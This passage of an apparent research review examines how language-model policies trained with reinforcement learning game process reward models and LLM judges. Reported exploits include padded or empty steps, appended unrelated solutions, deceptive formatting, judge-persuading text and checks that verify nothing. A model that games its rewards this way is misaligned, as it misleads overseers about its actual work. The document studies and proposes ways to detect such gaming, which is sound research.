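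In one solution, the task is to find the tenth term of a number sequence. The opening steps name stages of the work, such as establishing a formula, without doing any of it, and the reward model scored them between 0.93 and 0.98. Later steps are just single words and an emoji. These scored only 0.12 to 0.20, but the step scores were summed, so they still raised the solution's total, which reached 146.42.

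The researchers reproduced the flaw without training a model. They took correct solutions and either added nonsense steps at the end or repeated a step from the middle. The reward model gave the padded versions higher totals than the originals.

A policy still has an incentive to add steps when the reward uses the share of correct steps instead of their sum. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model that judges each step in writing and then gives an overall verdict. One of their rewards gave 60% of the weight to the verdict and 40% to the share of steps marked correct. The policy trained on it learned to split simple arithmetic into ever smaller steps. Its solution to one problem grew from 19 steps at training step 80 to 39 at training step 270.

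Suppose the reward model marks one step wrong in each version. The share of correct steps rises from 18/19 to 38/39, which raises the reward by

$$0.4\left(\frac{38}{39} - \frac{18}{19}\right) \approx 0.011$$

This is small, but if the rollouts in a group otherwise tie, dividing by the standard deviation turns it into a full-sized advantage, as it does with a judge's score that has a tiny weight.

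Gaming can also make a solution look shorter. When Rahman and colleagues tried a reward that divided each step's score by the number of steps, the policy packed entire solutions into one step. In *Stop Summation*, the policy also produced single-step solutions, because the method of comparing rollouts penalised those with more steps. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes both patterns in other work on mathematics, and neither improved accuracy. The policy adds or removes steps according to what the formula rewards, so a limit on length would catch only some of the gaming.

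Xie and colleagues saw a surge in self-correction phrases after a judge scored whole traces. This is the closest case to gaming for backtracking and verification, though the judge's score may not have caused the surge.

Models also check too much when no one rewards checking. DeepSeek scored reasoning problems with fixed rules, yet *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the model overthinks simple questions. Long and colleagues distinguish rechecking a result from rethinking, in which a model revises its strategy or reformulates the problem, and they consider rechecking the overused habit. Some of these extra checks are useful, since a model made more errors when Kang and colleagues stopped it at its first answer. So there is good evidence that models trained on outcomes make useful checks too often. The claim that a reward for checks would make this worse is an inference, mainly from what policies did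 when step scores rewarded extra steps.

### Checks that could not fail

A check is informative only if it could have given a different result. *REIN* (2026), a method that trains models to reflect on their reasoning and to abstain when unsure, calls a reflection that approves a wrong draft answer a "false endorsement". A reward for the presence of reflection gives a false endorsement the same score as a check that finds the error.

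*REIN* avoids this by comparing the reflection's verdict with whether the draft was correct. Even then, a model whose drafts are right 80% of the time can approve every draft and be right about 80% of them. The reward also doesn't depend on whether the reflection found the step that caused an error.

Useless checks are well documented in models trained on correct answers. Examples include the miscalculated check from Mang and colleagues and the check from Cai and colleagues that the model ignored when it submitted its answer. Neither is gaming, because these models were not rewarded for checking.

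*Stop Summation* trained Qwen models on a process reward model's step scores. When it added the scores together, the policy learned to write about how to approach a problem without ever solving it. The reward model scored these "thinking" steps much higher than others, probably because a plan makes few claims that could be marked wrong, while every line of calculation risks an error. Training collapsed at step 25. By step 80, the average benchmark score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B had fallen to about 30, from 39.5 before training.

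Like a plan that the model never carries out, an empty check looks like careful reasoning and is hard to fault. This is the best reason to expect a policy to learn empty checks if a judge rewards verification. That expectation is still an inference, because the reward model in *Stop Summation* scored steps for correctness, not for verification.

The paper is more hopeful, noting that exploiting a pattern is not always bad and giving backtracking and verification as patterns that improve reasoning. But the two works it cites for this, *DeepSeek-R1* and the Countdown experiments of Gandhi and colleagues, both rewarded correct answers, so a check could be reinforced only when it appeared in a successful rollout. If the check itself earns the reward, it can be reinforced even when it doesn't help.

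### Credit for missing work

The most dramatic failures happen when the scoring model credits a response for something it doesn't contain. In some runs, Rahman and colleagues placed no limits on what could follow the answer. The policy learned to attempt the problem, then append an unrelated problem it could already solve, along with the solution. The reward model judged the appended solution and gave it full marks. The training reward reached its maximum within 50 to 100 steps, while accuracy on competition mathematics fell to nearly zero.

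*Stop Summation* found an even simpler exploit, in which the policy replied with an irrelevant pleasantry or nothing. Its reward model scored each step using only the text up to that point, so it could not take into account that no solution would follow.

*A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes that models that score steps are more vulnerable to verbose, empty reasoning than models that score outcomes. The runs by Rahman and colleagues fit this ranking, but without the limits on format, even their outcome reward model collapsed suddenly after about step 400.

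These reward models were trained to score solutions, whereas *Self Rewarding Self Improving* (Simonds, Lopez and colleagues, 2025) used a prompted judge on Countdown. Qwen 2.5 7B solved the puzzles, and a fixed copy of the same model judged whether each answer was correct. The researchers showed the judge only the proposed answer, to keep persuasive explanations away from it. A program also checked every answer exactly, but its results were not used in the training reward.

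Simonds and colleagues tried four prompts for the judge. Early in training, it rejected nearly all wrong answers under each of them. Under the three less explicit prompts, the policy then found ways to get wrong answers accepted, and the judge's reward rose above the program's. The researchers describe these exploits as deceptive formatting and misleading calculations. The fourth and most explicit prompt resisted such exploits, and training with it improved performance by about 20%, about as much as training with the program did. Limiting the judge to the answer did not prevent gaming under the other three prompts, even though Countdown answers are short and easy to check.

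A judge can also fail when it is given the correct answer. *When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes an accident in one of sixteen training runs. Qwen3-4B was being trained to answer questions from HotpotQA, whose factual questions require combining information. GPT-4o compared each answer with a reference answer and supplied the reward. Little changed for about 400 steps, then the judged accuracy on SimpleQA, a separate set of factual questions, jumped from about 5% to about 95%.

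Su checked 150 SimpleQA answers from the end of training by searching them for the reference answer:

| Version of Qwen3-4B | Judged correct | Contained the reference | Share of accepted answers without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5.3% | 8.0% | 12% |
| Trained on HotpotQA only | 31.3% | 6.7% | 85% |
| Trained on a mixture of rewards | 4.7% | 10.0% | 29% |

According to the post's summary, 6.7% of accepted answers contained the reference, but in its table 6.7% is the share of all answers. Among accepted answers, the share was about 15%. By either figure, most of the answers the judge accepted were wrong. The post doesn't explain why judged accuracy is 31.3% in this sample when the training curve reached about 95%.

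The presentation had changed. The model's answers were longer and had headings, bullet points, bold text and sections of supposed background. On HotpotQA, 55% of them had a fabricated section of context, compared with at most 13% in any other run. When Su ran the judge five times on the same answers, it gave at least 95% of them the same grade every time, so its grades were not random.

To test the effect of style, Su asked GPT-4o to reformat answers from several models without changing their content, and judged them again. Answers from models that had not learned the exploit gained 7 to 13 percentage points, or 12 to 17 when a GPT-5 model did the reformatting. If the content stayed the same, this is strong evidence that the judge favours structured answers. But the post doesn't report how many of the reformatted answers contained the reference, and a stronger model might have corrected some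 of them. The model that had learned the exploit gained 10 points in one of its four tests and lost points in the other three, presumably because its style already suited the judge.

Su later replaced the judge's long prompt with a five-line one that has the judge check only whether two answers mean the same thing, and has not seen the problem since. That is encouraging, though only one run in sixteen had gone wrong with the old prompt.

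Simonds and Su both used judges that graded answers. A judge that reads the reasoning trace can make a related mistake. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) compared judging from the final output with judging from the full reasoning. On tasks with strict instructions, the trace might state a plan to write exactly three bullet points, and the judge would approve the plan and overlook an output that did not follow it. The judge's verdicts were not used to train the model.

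A judge might also credit a trace that says it will verify its answer and then doesn't. Zeng and colleagues made a similar mistake in labelling when they saw "implicit verification" in a solution that recalculated nothing. But the evidence that a policy learns to exploit such mistakes comes from rewards for correct answers and correct steps, and it is an inference that the same would happen with rewards for verification.

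### What has changed since DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek's developers tried process reward models while working on R1 and gave them up. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which traces how research projects developed, records their reasons. They found it hard to define a single step in general reasoning and to judge whether a step was correct. A reward based on a model's verdicts also "inevitably leads to reward hacking", in their words, and required a system for retraining the reward model.

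Prompting a judge avoids the expense of training one, but it does not make a step any easier to define, as the disagreements over planning and reasoning labels show.

Gaming no longer looks inevitable. Rahman and colleagues got good results by accepting only solutions with exactly one final answer and nothing after it, and by rewarding the overall verdict instead of the number or share of correct steps. A policy trained with a reward model that wrote out its reasons before judging each step averaged 47.4% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for a policy trained on reference answers. The reward model had learned from the verdicts of a larger Qwen model, so the extra accuracy may partly reflect the larger model's knowledge of mathematics.

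In *Stop Summation*, using the lowest step score instead of the sum let the policy improve for a while, but gaming still appeared around step 270, when the process reward rose and correctness fell sharply. Gaming occurred in every experiment that used process rewards alone. Adding reference answers for 800 of the 8,000 problems made training stable, and the resulting model scored higher than one trained with reference answers for all of them.

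Even that mixture failed in another run, which doubled the weight of the process rewards. At step 361, some correct answers began to contain long stretches of repetition, and by step 365 training had collapsed. The researchers tried using a program to detect the repetition and giving these answers no reward, but the policy learned to repeat itself in ways that the program missed.

The current version of *DeepSeek-R1* claims more narrowly that rewards assigned by a model become easier to exploit as training continues. For tasks without a reliable reward, its developers limited reinforcement learning to hundreds of steps. The timing of the failures supports their caution. Su's model seemed normal for about 400 steps, and the outcome reward model of Rahman and colleagues seemed normal for about as long, so a shorter run could have ended with good results before the policy found the exploit.

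## What decides whether a judge will be exploited?

Su trained sixteen models against a judge with the same flawed prompt, and only one learned to exploit it. Exploitation evidently requires both a flaw in the judge and a policy that produces text triggering that flaw, often enough and for enough reward that training reinforces the behavior. Several experiments from 2026 measured these conditions, but none rewarded backtracking or verification, so applying their results to such rewards requires some inference.

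### An exact score for stated reasons

Arunkumar and colleagues could exactly score their model's explanations of access decisions because the rules depend on ten features, such as the user's role and the destination. These features can combine in only 124,416 ways, so a program can try them all. A set of features is a sufficient reason for a decision if their values guarantee it, whatever values the other features take. The reason is minimal if removing any feature would break the guarantee.

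The true reward depends on precision *P*, the share of the cited features that belong to some minimal reason, and recall *R*, the share of a minimal reason that the explanation covers. Apart from small penalties for excess length and for stating the wrong decision, it is

$$\frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

Late in one run, the policy justified a blocked request by citing eight features, only three of which mattered. Precision was 3/8 and recall was 1, for a true reward of 0.55. But that run's training reward measured only whether the cited features were sufficient. The explanation received the maximum training reward because the three relevant features were sufficient together, and adding five irrelevant ones didn't change that.

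After 150 steps of training on this proxy (an imperfect stand-in for the true reward), the policy scored 0.940 by the proxy on new requests, but its true score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. In a second run, the true score ended at 0.639. Training on the exact reward instead raised the true score to an average of 0.871. The policy had learned to pad its reasons, and in the first run the number of features it cited rose from 6.0 to 7.5. Its explanations shrank from 65 words to 57, so a length limit would not have caught the padding.

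### Selection error and the sign of the gap

Arunkumar and colleagues summarise a reward's faults with two numbers, which they can measure without training a policy. Selection error is the probability that the reward prefers the worse of two explanations whose true rewards differ, counting a tie as half an error. The signed gap is the average amount by which the reward exceeds the true reward. A reward or judge is optimistic if this gap is positive and pessimistic if negative.

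Here is a small example, with an invented third row:

| Explanation cites | True reward | Proxy |
|---|---|---|
| The three relevant features | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The same three and five irrelevant ones | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| Only irrelevant features | 0 | 0.30 |

The proxy ties the first two explanations and ranks both above the third, so its selection error over the three pairs is 0.5/3, or about 0.17. Its signed gap is (0 + 0.45 + 0.30)/3 = +0.25, which makes it optimistic.

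A judge can be pessimistic without making any selection error. If it took 0.2 off every true score, for example, GRPO would learn the same from it as from the exact reward, because GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, which removes the 0.2.

### Padding, saturation, dilution and no harm

The researchers built seven kinds of flawed reward and trained a 4-billion-parameter model on each. The model's true score was 0.731 before training. Where the table gives two final scores, they come from two runs.

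| Training reward | Selection error | Signed gap | True score after training | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 | Improvement |
| Sufficiency | 0.209 | +0.185 | 0.667, 0.639 | Padding |
| Recall without precision | 0.193 | +0.052 | 0.692 | Padding |
| Correct decision only | 0.453 | +0.163 | 0.714 | Saturation |
| Random errors, 5% per feature | 0.080 | −0.027 | 0.821 | Dilution |
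| Random errors, 15% per feature | 0.192 | −0.060 | 0.678, 0.648 | Dilution |
| Random errors, 30% per feature | 0.351 | −0.117 | 0.641 | Dilution |
| One access rule missing | 0.066 | −0.083 | 0.875, 0.840 | No harm |
| Similar features merged | 0.036 | +0.020 | 0.844, 0.806 | Little or no harm |
| Language model finds the cited features | 0.090 | −0.067 | 0.865 | No harm |

Padding occurred when an extra citation could raise the reward but never lower it. Saturation is the loss of signal described earlier. Dilution comes from random errors, which the policy cannot exploit. With ten features, a 15% error rate per feature corrupts the scoring of 1 − 0.85<sup>10</sup>, or about 80%, of explanations. The harmless rewards were often wrong about the level of quality but mostly ranked explanations correctly.

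The paper's title, *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, describes the way these rewards fail more accurately than the amount of damage they do. In the table, the sufficiency reward and the reward with 15% random errors have similar selection errors, and the policies trained on them end up about equally far below the exact-reward average. The optimistic reward looks worse only after adjusting for the many steps on which it gave every rollout the same score and so provided no training signal. Per step with a signal, optimistic rewards did about 2.3 times as much damage as random errors for the same selection error.

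A replication in different software is stronger evidence. In it, the 15% random errors lowered performance by only 0.018 and 0.012 in two runs, while the sufficiency reward lowered it by 0.083 and 0.093, and recall without precision lowered it by 0.122. The sufficiency reward lowered performance in all ten replication runs, and by more than two standard errors in seven of them. But the drop was never more than 0.096, compared with an average of 0.218 in the original runs, and the researchers could not explain the difference. Selection error and sign can therefore indicate a problem without predicting its size.

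The policy's ability also mattered. Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, lost 0.017 under the sufficiency reward after brief preparation for the task and 0.087 after longer preparation. One pair of runs is weak evidence, but a policy presumably has to explain decisions fairly well before it can learn to pad its explanations effectively.

If these outcomes carry over to verification, rewarding an uncapped count of checks should lead to padding, and rewarding a yes/no flag should lead to saturation. A verification judge's selection error would be harder to measure, because researchers would need pairs of traces for which they already know which trace has the better checking, and no program can determine that for most problems.

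### Finding reasons is easier than grading them

The harmless language-model judge, a small model from Anthropic's Claude family, only had to list the features each explanation cited, without deciding whether they mattered. A program then compared the list with the exact reasons and calculated the reward.

The judge can find the answer to its question in the text. If an explanation mentions the user's role, the judge only has to recognise the mention, however persuasive the rest is. If a policy pads its explanation, the judge has more features to list, and the program then lowers the precision. A judge that grades the explanation as a whole would have to identify which features affect the decision, and a confident paragraph about an irrelevant one could mislead it.

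Judging verification combines these two tasks. In Salimi and colleagues' experiments, Gemini did something close to extraction when it quoted each instance of backtracking. But finding the sentence "Check: 25 + 3 + 4 = 32, correct" is easier than establishing that the check overlooks the missing 30. A program can establish that on Countdown, but for an open-ended argument the judge would have to do it, and the experiments did not test a judge in that role.

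The language-model judge was also used in only one run, and the direction of its error depended on the text it read. It scored the researchers' test explanations slightly too low, but it gave the policy's own explanations at the start of training an average of 0.884, against a true score of 0.731. The researchers had expected gaming because of this overscoring, but the judge's low selection error was the better guide in this case.

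### Which flaw the policy finds first

Selection error describes a reward on a chosen set of texts, but a policy learns only from texts it writes. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, combine the two sides in a measure they call exposure:

$$\text{exposure} = N \times p \times \text{FPR}$$

*N* is the number of responses per training step, *p* is the share of the starting policy's responses that show a particular flawed pattern, and FPR is the judge's false-positive rate for that pattern. Exposure is therefore the expected number of times per step that the judge rewards the pattern.

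One of their runs compares two ways of asserting that an answer is correct without solving the problem. With 256 responses per step, the numbers were:

| Pattern | Share of responses | False-positive rate | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claiming authority for the answer | 2.13% | 61% | 3.33 |
| Offering an explanation with no working | 0.59% | 90% | 1.35 |

The empty explanation fooled the judge more easily, but the policy claimed authority more than three times as often as it gave an empty explanation. Training amplified the claim of authority first, at step 60, as its higher exposure had predicted.

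In the full experiment, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics problems with whole-number answers. Seven judges, used one at a time, compared its answers with reference answers and supplied the only reward. The researchers had measured each judge's response to 14 known patterns, ranging from a lone bracket to the words "Thought process:". A program with the correct answers monitored the runs. The researchers counted a pattern as exploited when wrong answers that used it and fooled the judge rose by at least five percentage points in two successive tests.

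The policy exploited the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. The pattern it exploited first had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but the highest false-positive rate in only 6. That pattern was the policy's most frequent in only 2 runs, and in 5 it had neither the highest false-positive rate nor the highest frequency.

A judge's general accuracy did not predict whether it would be exploited. One judge marked 97.9% of the policy's ordinary answers correctly (averaging its accuracy on right and wrong answers) and was exploited in all three runs on hard problems. The model it came from scored 93.3% and was exploited in one. The more accurate judge accepted a lone bracket as an answer on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the other, but this barely affected its measured accuracy because ordinary answers rarely consist of a lone bracket. Newer models can have the same flaw. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B,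 released in 2026, accepted the bracket on 84.7% of problems, while Qwen3.8-27B accepted each of the 14 patterns on at most 1.5%.

The timing was also fairly regular. Patterns with an exposure below 1.92 were never exploited in the main runs, and above that level the time until exploitation was roughly 280 steps divided by the exposure. The researchers then used this relationship to predict the results of ten further runs before training them. In six, they chose two patterns for which exposure gave a different prediction from either the false-positive rate or the policy's habits, and exposure correctly predicted which pattern the policy would exploit every time. In the other four, they blocked one pattern by rule, and exposure gave the correct prediction in three, while the false-positive rate gave it in none.

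Exposure predicts which exploit comes first, but another may replace it. In three of the six runs with two patterns, the other pattern replaced the first after 10, 20 and 130 steps because the judge accepted it more often. Once the first exploit fills most of a group, only a pattern with a higher acceptance rate can beat the group's average.

The researchers had taught these policies the patterns by fine-tuning them on 2,000 of the base model's own correct answers, with about a quarter (3% to 3.8% in the two-pattern runs) replaced by examples of the flawed patterns. Three control runs without such examples showed no exploitation within 300 steps. Before fine-tuning, only 19 of 174,760 responses had shown any of the patterns, which implies an exposure below 0.03 even with a judge that accepts all of them. Dividing 280 by 0.03 would put exploitation more than 9,000 steps away, but that is far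 outside the range in which the researchers tested the formula.

Written checks are a different case because reasoning models already write so many. Lee and colleagues counted about 25 per trace, so a policy can produce an empty one without help. However, if a judge credits the checks in nearly every rollout, no rollout gains an advantage from them. It would be useful to compare particular kinds of check, such as repeating a sum and substituting an answer back into the problem, by how often the policy writes each and how much credit the judge gives it.

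### Why only hard prompts led to exploitation

Twelve of the main comparisons used the same judge and starting policy on two sets of problems, one hard and one easy. The base model had solved the hard problems in one or two of eight attempts and the easy ones in five to seven. In seven of these comparisons, the policy exploited the judge only on the hard problems, and in none did it exploit the judge only on the easy ones.

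The judges accepted 14.7% of responses with a flawed pattern on both hard and easy problems. The difference came from how often they rewarded the other responses. Early in training, the exploitable judges accepted 19% to 23% of all responses on hard problems and 61% to 67% on easy ones. A reward gives a response a larger advantage when fewer others in its group receive it, and at these rates an accepted exploit had about 2.6 times the advantage on a hard problem that it had on an easy one.

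Ordinary attempts are also a better alternative to exploiting the judge when problems are easy. If a judge accepts an exploit 61% of the time and an ordinary attempt 65% of the time, the exploit is slightly worse than trying to solve the problem. On a hard problem, where ordinary attempts succeed a fifth of the time, the same exploit triples the chance of a reward. The comparison is imperfect because the hard and easy problems came from different mixtures of sources.

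When the reward is for verification, a prompt is "hard" in this sense if the judge credits few rollouts, whether or not the mathematics is difficult. Kang and colleagues found that models reflect less on difficult problems, so difficult problems may often be "hard" in this sense too. On problems that are both, a policy could gain a large advantage by adding one plausible check to a wrong solution.

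### When an exploited pattern spoils the answers

Gaming does not always make a model worse. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models to add and subtract decimals with an exact checker to which they had added deliberate errors. One version of the checker accepted any response containing the word "Certainly". The model learned to start with that word and then mostly calculated correctly, so its accuracy stopped improving but did not fall much. Another version accepted any response containing "python". That model learned to write imitation code followed by an arbitrary number, and its accuracy fell to nearly zero.

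To explain the difference, the researchers averaged the true advantage of all the responses that contain a pattern:

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|} \sum_{i \in S_t} A_i^*$$

*S<sub>t</sub>* is the set of responses that contain pattern *t*, and *A<sub>i</sub>*<sup>*</sup> is the advantage response *i* would get from an exact reward. *C* is positive if the pattern tends to occur in correct responses. In runs with many three-token phrases, common phrases with a negative *C* led to collapse, and those with a positive *C* usually led to a plateau. Rare phrases with a negative *C* tended to disappear before they did harm.

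The initial error rate was a poor predictor of damage here too. The researchers compared a checker that accepted numbers somewhat above or below the right answer with one that accepted only those on one side. The one-sided checker made fewer errors at the start but did more damage, apparently because it consistently pushed the model in one direction, towards either overestimates or underestimates.

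False rejections were much less harmful. In an extreme test, the checker rejected every correct answer written in English. One model learned to answer in Chinese, and the other learned to write answers that the language-identification program misclassified. Both then improved. This fits the asymmetry between optimistic and pessimistic rewards, since a policy can learn to avoid a consistent false rejection but must still answer correctly to earn a reward.

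*C* is useful for verification because researchers can estimate it from ordinary rollouts, at least where answers can be checked. For most of the models Feng and colleagues tested, traces with less review were more often correct. This suggests that *C* is negative for heavy reviewing, which is a bad sign for rewarding the amount of review. A smaller bonus on top of a reward for correctness should be less dangerous than the deliberately flawed checkers, which gave full reward to a wrong answer with the right pattern.

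### Errors that need no trick

Empty symbols and magic words are easy to filter out once someone knows about them. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) studied a subtler failure without adding any flawed examples to the training data. Two small Qwen models solved grade-school word problems, and a fixed judge read each solution without a reference answer. The reward depended on how strongly the judge favoured "Yes" over "No" when asked whether the final answer was correct.

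In all eleven pairings of policy and judge for which Wang recorded acceptance, the judge accepted more of the policy's answers after training. Average accuracy did not rise by more than four percentage points at any stage in any of the twelve pairings tested, and in several it fell sharply. In the worst case, the judge accepted every answer by step 150, when only 2% were correct, down from 33%. When Wang rewarded true correctness instead, the larger policy gained 5.4 points. The smaller one showed no clear gain, so the judges may not have caused its lack of improvement, although they did cause its worst declines.

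The wrong solutions that the judges accepted were mostly fluent, with one bad step or a wrong set-up. In one, three people draw 5, 8 and 28 pictures, and the solution gives the total as 31 instead of 41. The strongest judge in the experiment, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, accepted it. Judging these solutions is closer to judging verification than judging a lone bracket is, because a judge that overlooks a wrong sum in a solution could easily overlook the same sum in a line that begins with "Check".

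Exposure helps explain why these runs needed no seeding. At the start, about 77% of the smaller policy's sampled solutions were wrong, and the strongest judge accepted about 16% of those. That is roughly eight accepted errors in each step of 64 rollouts. The errors did not all share one pattern, so this number is not directly comparable with the threshold of 1.92, but the policy had plenty of rewarded mistakes to learn from.

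Wang measured judge quality by AUC, the probability that a judge scores a random correct solution above a random wrong one. With ties counted as half, this equals 1 minus the selection error for right and wrong solutions, so the two studies measured nearly the same thing. Their results broadly agree. Judges with a higher AUC were generally fooled less deeply (a rank correlation of −0.69), and within each family of models the larger judge did better.

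The relationship is loose, though. Three judges with AUCs between 0.829 and 0.844 for the smaller policy came to accept 67% to 85% of the wrong solutions they could newly have accepted. Knowing a judge's size is no substitute for testing it either, since among judges of 7 to 8 billion parameters that share ranged from 37% for Qwen to 85% for OLMo.

Wrong responses that the judge accepts can also become more common through training. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, simulated policies some of whose accepted responses were wrong. When wrong responses made up 10% of the accepted ones at the start, correctness rose with the reward. At 30% it rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell from the start. Errors contribute to each update in proportion to their share of the rewarded responses, so training reinforces them more strongly as they become more common, unless learning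 from the correct responses counteracts this.

Moya and colleagues saw the same pattern in a small language model that had learned from equal numbers of correct and deceptive examples. The model had to replace every digit in a sequence, but the checker tested only the last two. By the end of training, the checker accepted 99.4% of the model's responses, but only 2.2% were correct. They also prove that it is impossible to tell from the training record (the prompts, responses and verdicts) which accepted responses are wrong, or whether any are. A run that rewards empty checks could look as successful in that record as one that teaches useful checking.

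### Judges that reason before scoring

Many recent judges write out their reasoning before giving a score. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested whether this makes them harder to exploit. The tasks were general requests, such as writing an essay, for which no program can compute a true reward, so the researchers substituted scores from 0 to 9 given by a stronger reference judge, gpt-oss-120b.

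They trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce these scores. Some gave a score directly, while others first wrote reasoning in the style of the reference judge. Each judge then supplied the reward for training policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters. The reference judge also scored the results, but those scores were not part of the reward.

Every policy trained with a non-reasoning judge eventually gamed it. The training judge's scores approached the maximum while the reference judge's scores fell, and using a larger judge only delayed this. With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, both scores rose. The reference score climbed slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster.

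The researchers found the explanation for that late jump when they read 100 outputs from one of the most successful policies. The policy consistently failed to do what the user had asked and instead wrote text designed to persuade a judge that the response deserved full marks. Changing the reference judge's prompt, including adding rules aimed at this tactic, did not stop it from working. The tactic also worked on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model that was not used in the training. On a creative-writing benchmark, GPT-4.1 preferred this policy's responses to those of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time.

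Training with the reasoning judges therefore produced responses that the reference judge scored higher, which does not mean the responses were better. The experiment used the reference judge to measure success, and a policy could exploit that judge without training on its scores. The exact programs in the access-rule and mathematics experiments did not have this weakness.

Nor could the researchers have predicted the results from how well the judges agreed with the reference judge on a fixed set of responses. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, here multiplied by 100:

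| Training judge | Agreement | Reference score by the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Fell |
| 8B, reasoning not copied from the reference judge | 86.0 | Fell |
| 4B, reasoning copied from the reference judge | 85.9 | Rose |
| 8B, reasoning copied from the reference judge | 89.3 | Rose |

Training against the judge with the lowest agreement produced a policy that the reference judge rated highly, while training against the one with the highest agreement did not. Liu and colleagues conclude that access to the reference judge's reasoning was essential. One possible reason is that a judge that copies this reasoning also copies its blind spots, so a policy that learns to exploit the small judge can also exploit the reference judge.

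Judges that reasoned longer did better by the same measure. Policies gamed judges more severely when the judges had learned to reason in about 43 tokens than when they used about 200, and judges that used nearly 1,000 did best. None of these comparisons shows that longer reasoning made the responses more useful to a person.

GPT-4.1's verdicts show that an exploit can also work on a judge that wasn't used in training. Gemini's favourable verdicts on Salimi and colleagues' traces are therefore weaker evidence than their models' higher accuracy on new tasks.

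Persuasive text is harder to discount when a judge grades verification. An essay judge can be prompted to disregard anything the policy writes about the quality of its own work, but verification consists largely of such remarks. "I have confirmed that this is correct" may report a real check or merely praise the solution, and the judge has to read the preceding work to tell which.

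## How can learned behaviour be told from its appearance?

Even a judge that reads the preceding work closely will miss some cases where the model claims to have checked an answer but hasn't. Measuring whether the model corrects its mistakes is more informative.

### Counting corrected errors

The quantity that matters for verification is the correction rate, the share of the errors present before a check that the check corrects. Its counterpart is the spoiling rate, the share of right answers that the model turns wrong. If a share *a* of a model's first answers are right, and it then corrects a share *r* of the wrong ones and spoils a share *s* of the right ones, its final accuracy is

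$$a(1 - s) + (1 - a)r$$

Here is an invented example with two models and 100 problems:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Problems with a written check | 95 | 50 |
| Right first answers | 70 | 70 |
| Errors corrected | 1 of 30 | 18 of 30 |
| Right answers spoiled | 0 of 70 | 2 of 70 |
| Final accuracy | 71% | 86% |

A judge that records only whether a check is present scores A at 0.95 and B at 0.50, although A's correction rate is 3% and B's is 60%. Training on that score would push B to behave more like A.

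Dividing by all 30 errors penalises a model for wrong answers it never checked. If B checked only 20 of its 30 wrong answers, its checks fixed 90% of the errors they could have caught, and its remaining weakness is choosing when to check.

How often a model changes right answers to wrong ones matters more as the model improves. If 90% of its first answers are right and it corrects 20% of the wrong ones, it gains two right answers per 100 problems. It loses that gain if it also changes about 2.2% of its right answers to wrong ones.

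Real models can differ in the same way as A and B. Guo, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *AhaPro*, gave eleven recent models 400 rebus puzzles, in which pictures and the arrangement of characters stand for a word or phrase. They compared the first and last answers in each trace, and also recorded how often a model wrote that the evidence conflicted with its current answer, which is close to a failed check. These are four of the models:

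| Model | Traces that note a conflict | Wrong first answers corrected | Right first answers spoiled | Accuracy, first to last answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 78.3% | 11.8% | 5.3% | 52.5% to 55.3% |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 77.8% | 9.9% | 4.3% | 31.6% to 37.0% |
| MiniMax M3 | 42.2% | 3.9% | 11.1% | 10.5% to 12.8% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 38.0% | 22.8% | 5.9% | 50.0% to 58.4% |

Qwen 3.7 Plus noted conflicts twice as often as Qwen 3.8 Max but corrected its wrong answers at less than half the rate, so a score based on the presence of noted conflicts would rank the two models in the wrong order. Part of the difference in conflicts arises because Qwen 3.8 Max had fewer wrong first answers to object to. The last three columns exclude traces without a readable first and last answer.

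Depending on the model, between 33% and 67% of the traces that noted a conflict contained no effective revision afterwards. Models also found better interpretations and then dropped them. Doubao 2.1 Pro dropped 653 of the 1,084 it found.

### Tests around a training run

If a judge's reward has taught a policy to verify, the policy's correction rate should rise. Researchers can measure that rate on problems with known answers, provided they don't include it in the reward. It then serves as a true reward, as the exact score did in Arunkumar and colleagues' experiments. If the judge finds more verification while the correction rate stays flat, the policy has learned to write checks that don't help it correct errors.

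Overall accuracy is a less specific measure, because a policy can become more accurate without getting better at checking its answers. In the two models that Kang and colleagues compared before and after reinforcement learning, nearly all the improvement in accuracy came from the first answer.

A second judge not used in training can expose tricks that work only on the first. If its scores fall while the training judge's scores rise, the policy is probably gaming the reward. Agreement between the judges is much weaker evidence that the policy has learned the behaviour, because one exploit can work on both, as GPT-4.1's verdicts showed in Liu and colleagues' experiment.

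Researchers can also make the trained model the judge, which tests its ability to spot errors separately from its ability to solve problems. *To Mix or To Merge* had versions of a small Qwen model read their own traces and predict whether each answer was right. The average judging score fell from 83.3 after supervised fine-tuning to 58.1 after further reinforcement learning on five kinds of task together, while accuracy on the 2024 AIME problems rose from 56% to 81%. Training on tool use alone instead raised the judging score to 91.1. The scores are not strictly comparable, because each version judged different traces. The largest fall was on instruction-following tasks, but the score also fell on mathematics, coding and science, so a model can get better at solving problems while getting worse at recognising its own mistakes.

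More checking usually makes traces longer, and the extra length may improve results by itself. A fair comparison gives both models the same token budget, or lets the model with shorter traces use its spare tokens on another attempt. Sorting finished traces by length is less reliable, because a model may write more when a problem is hard for it.

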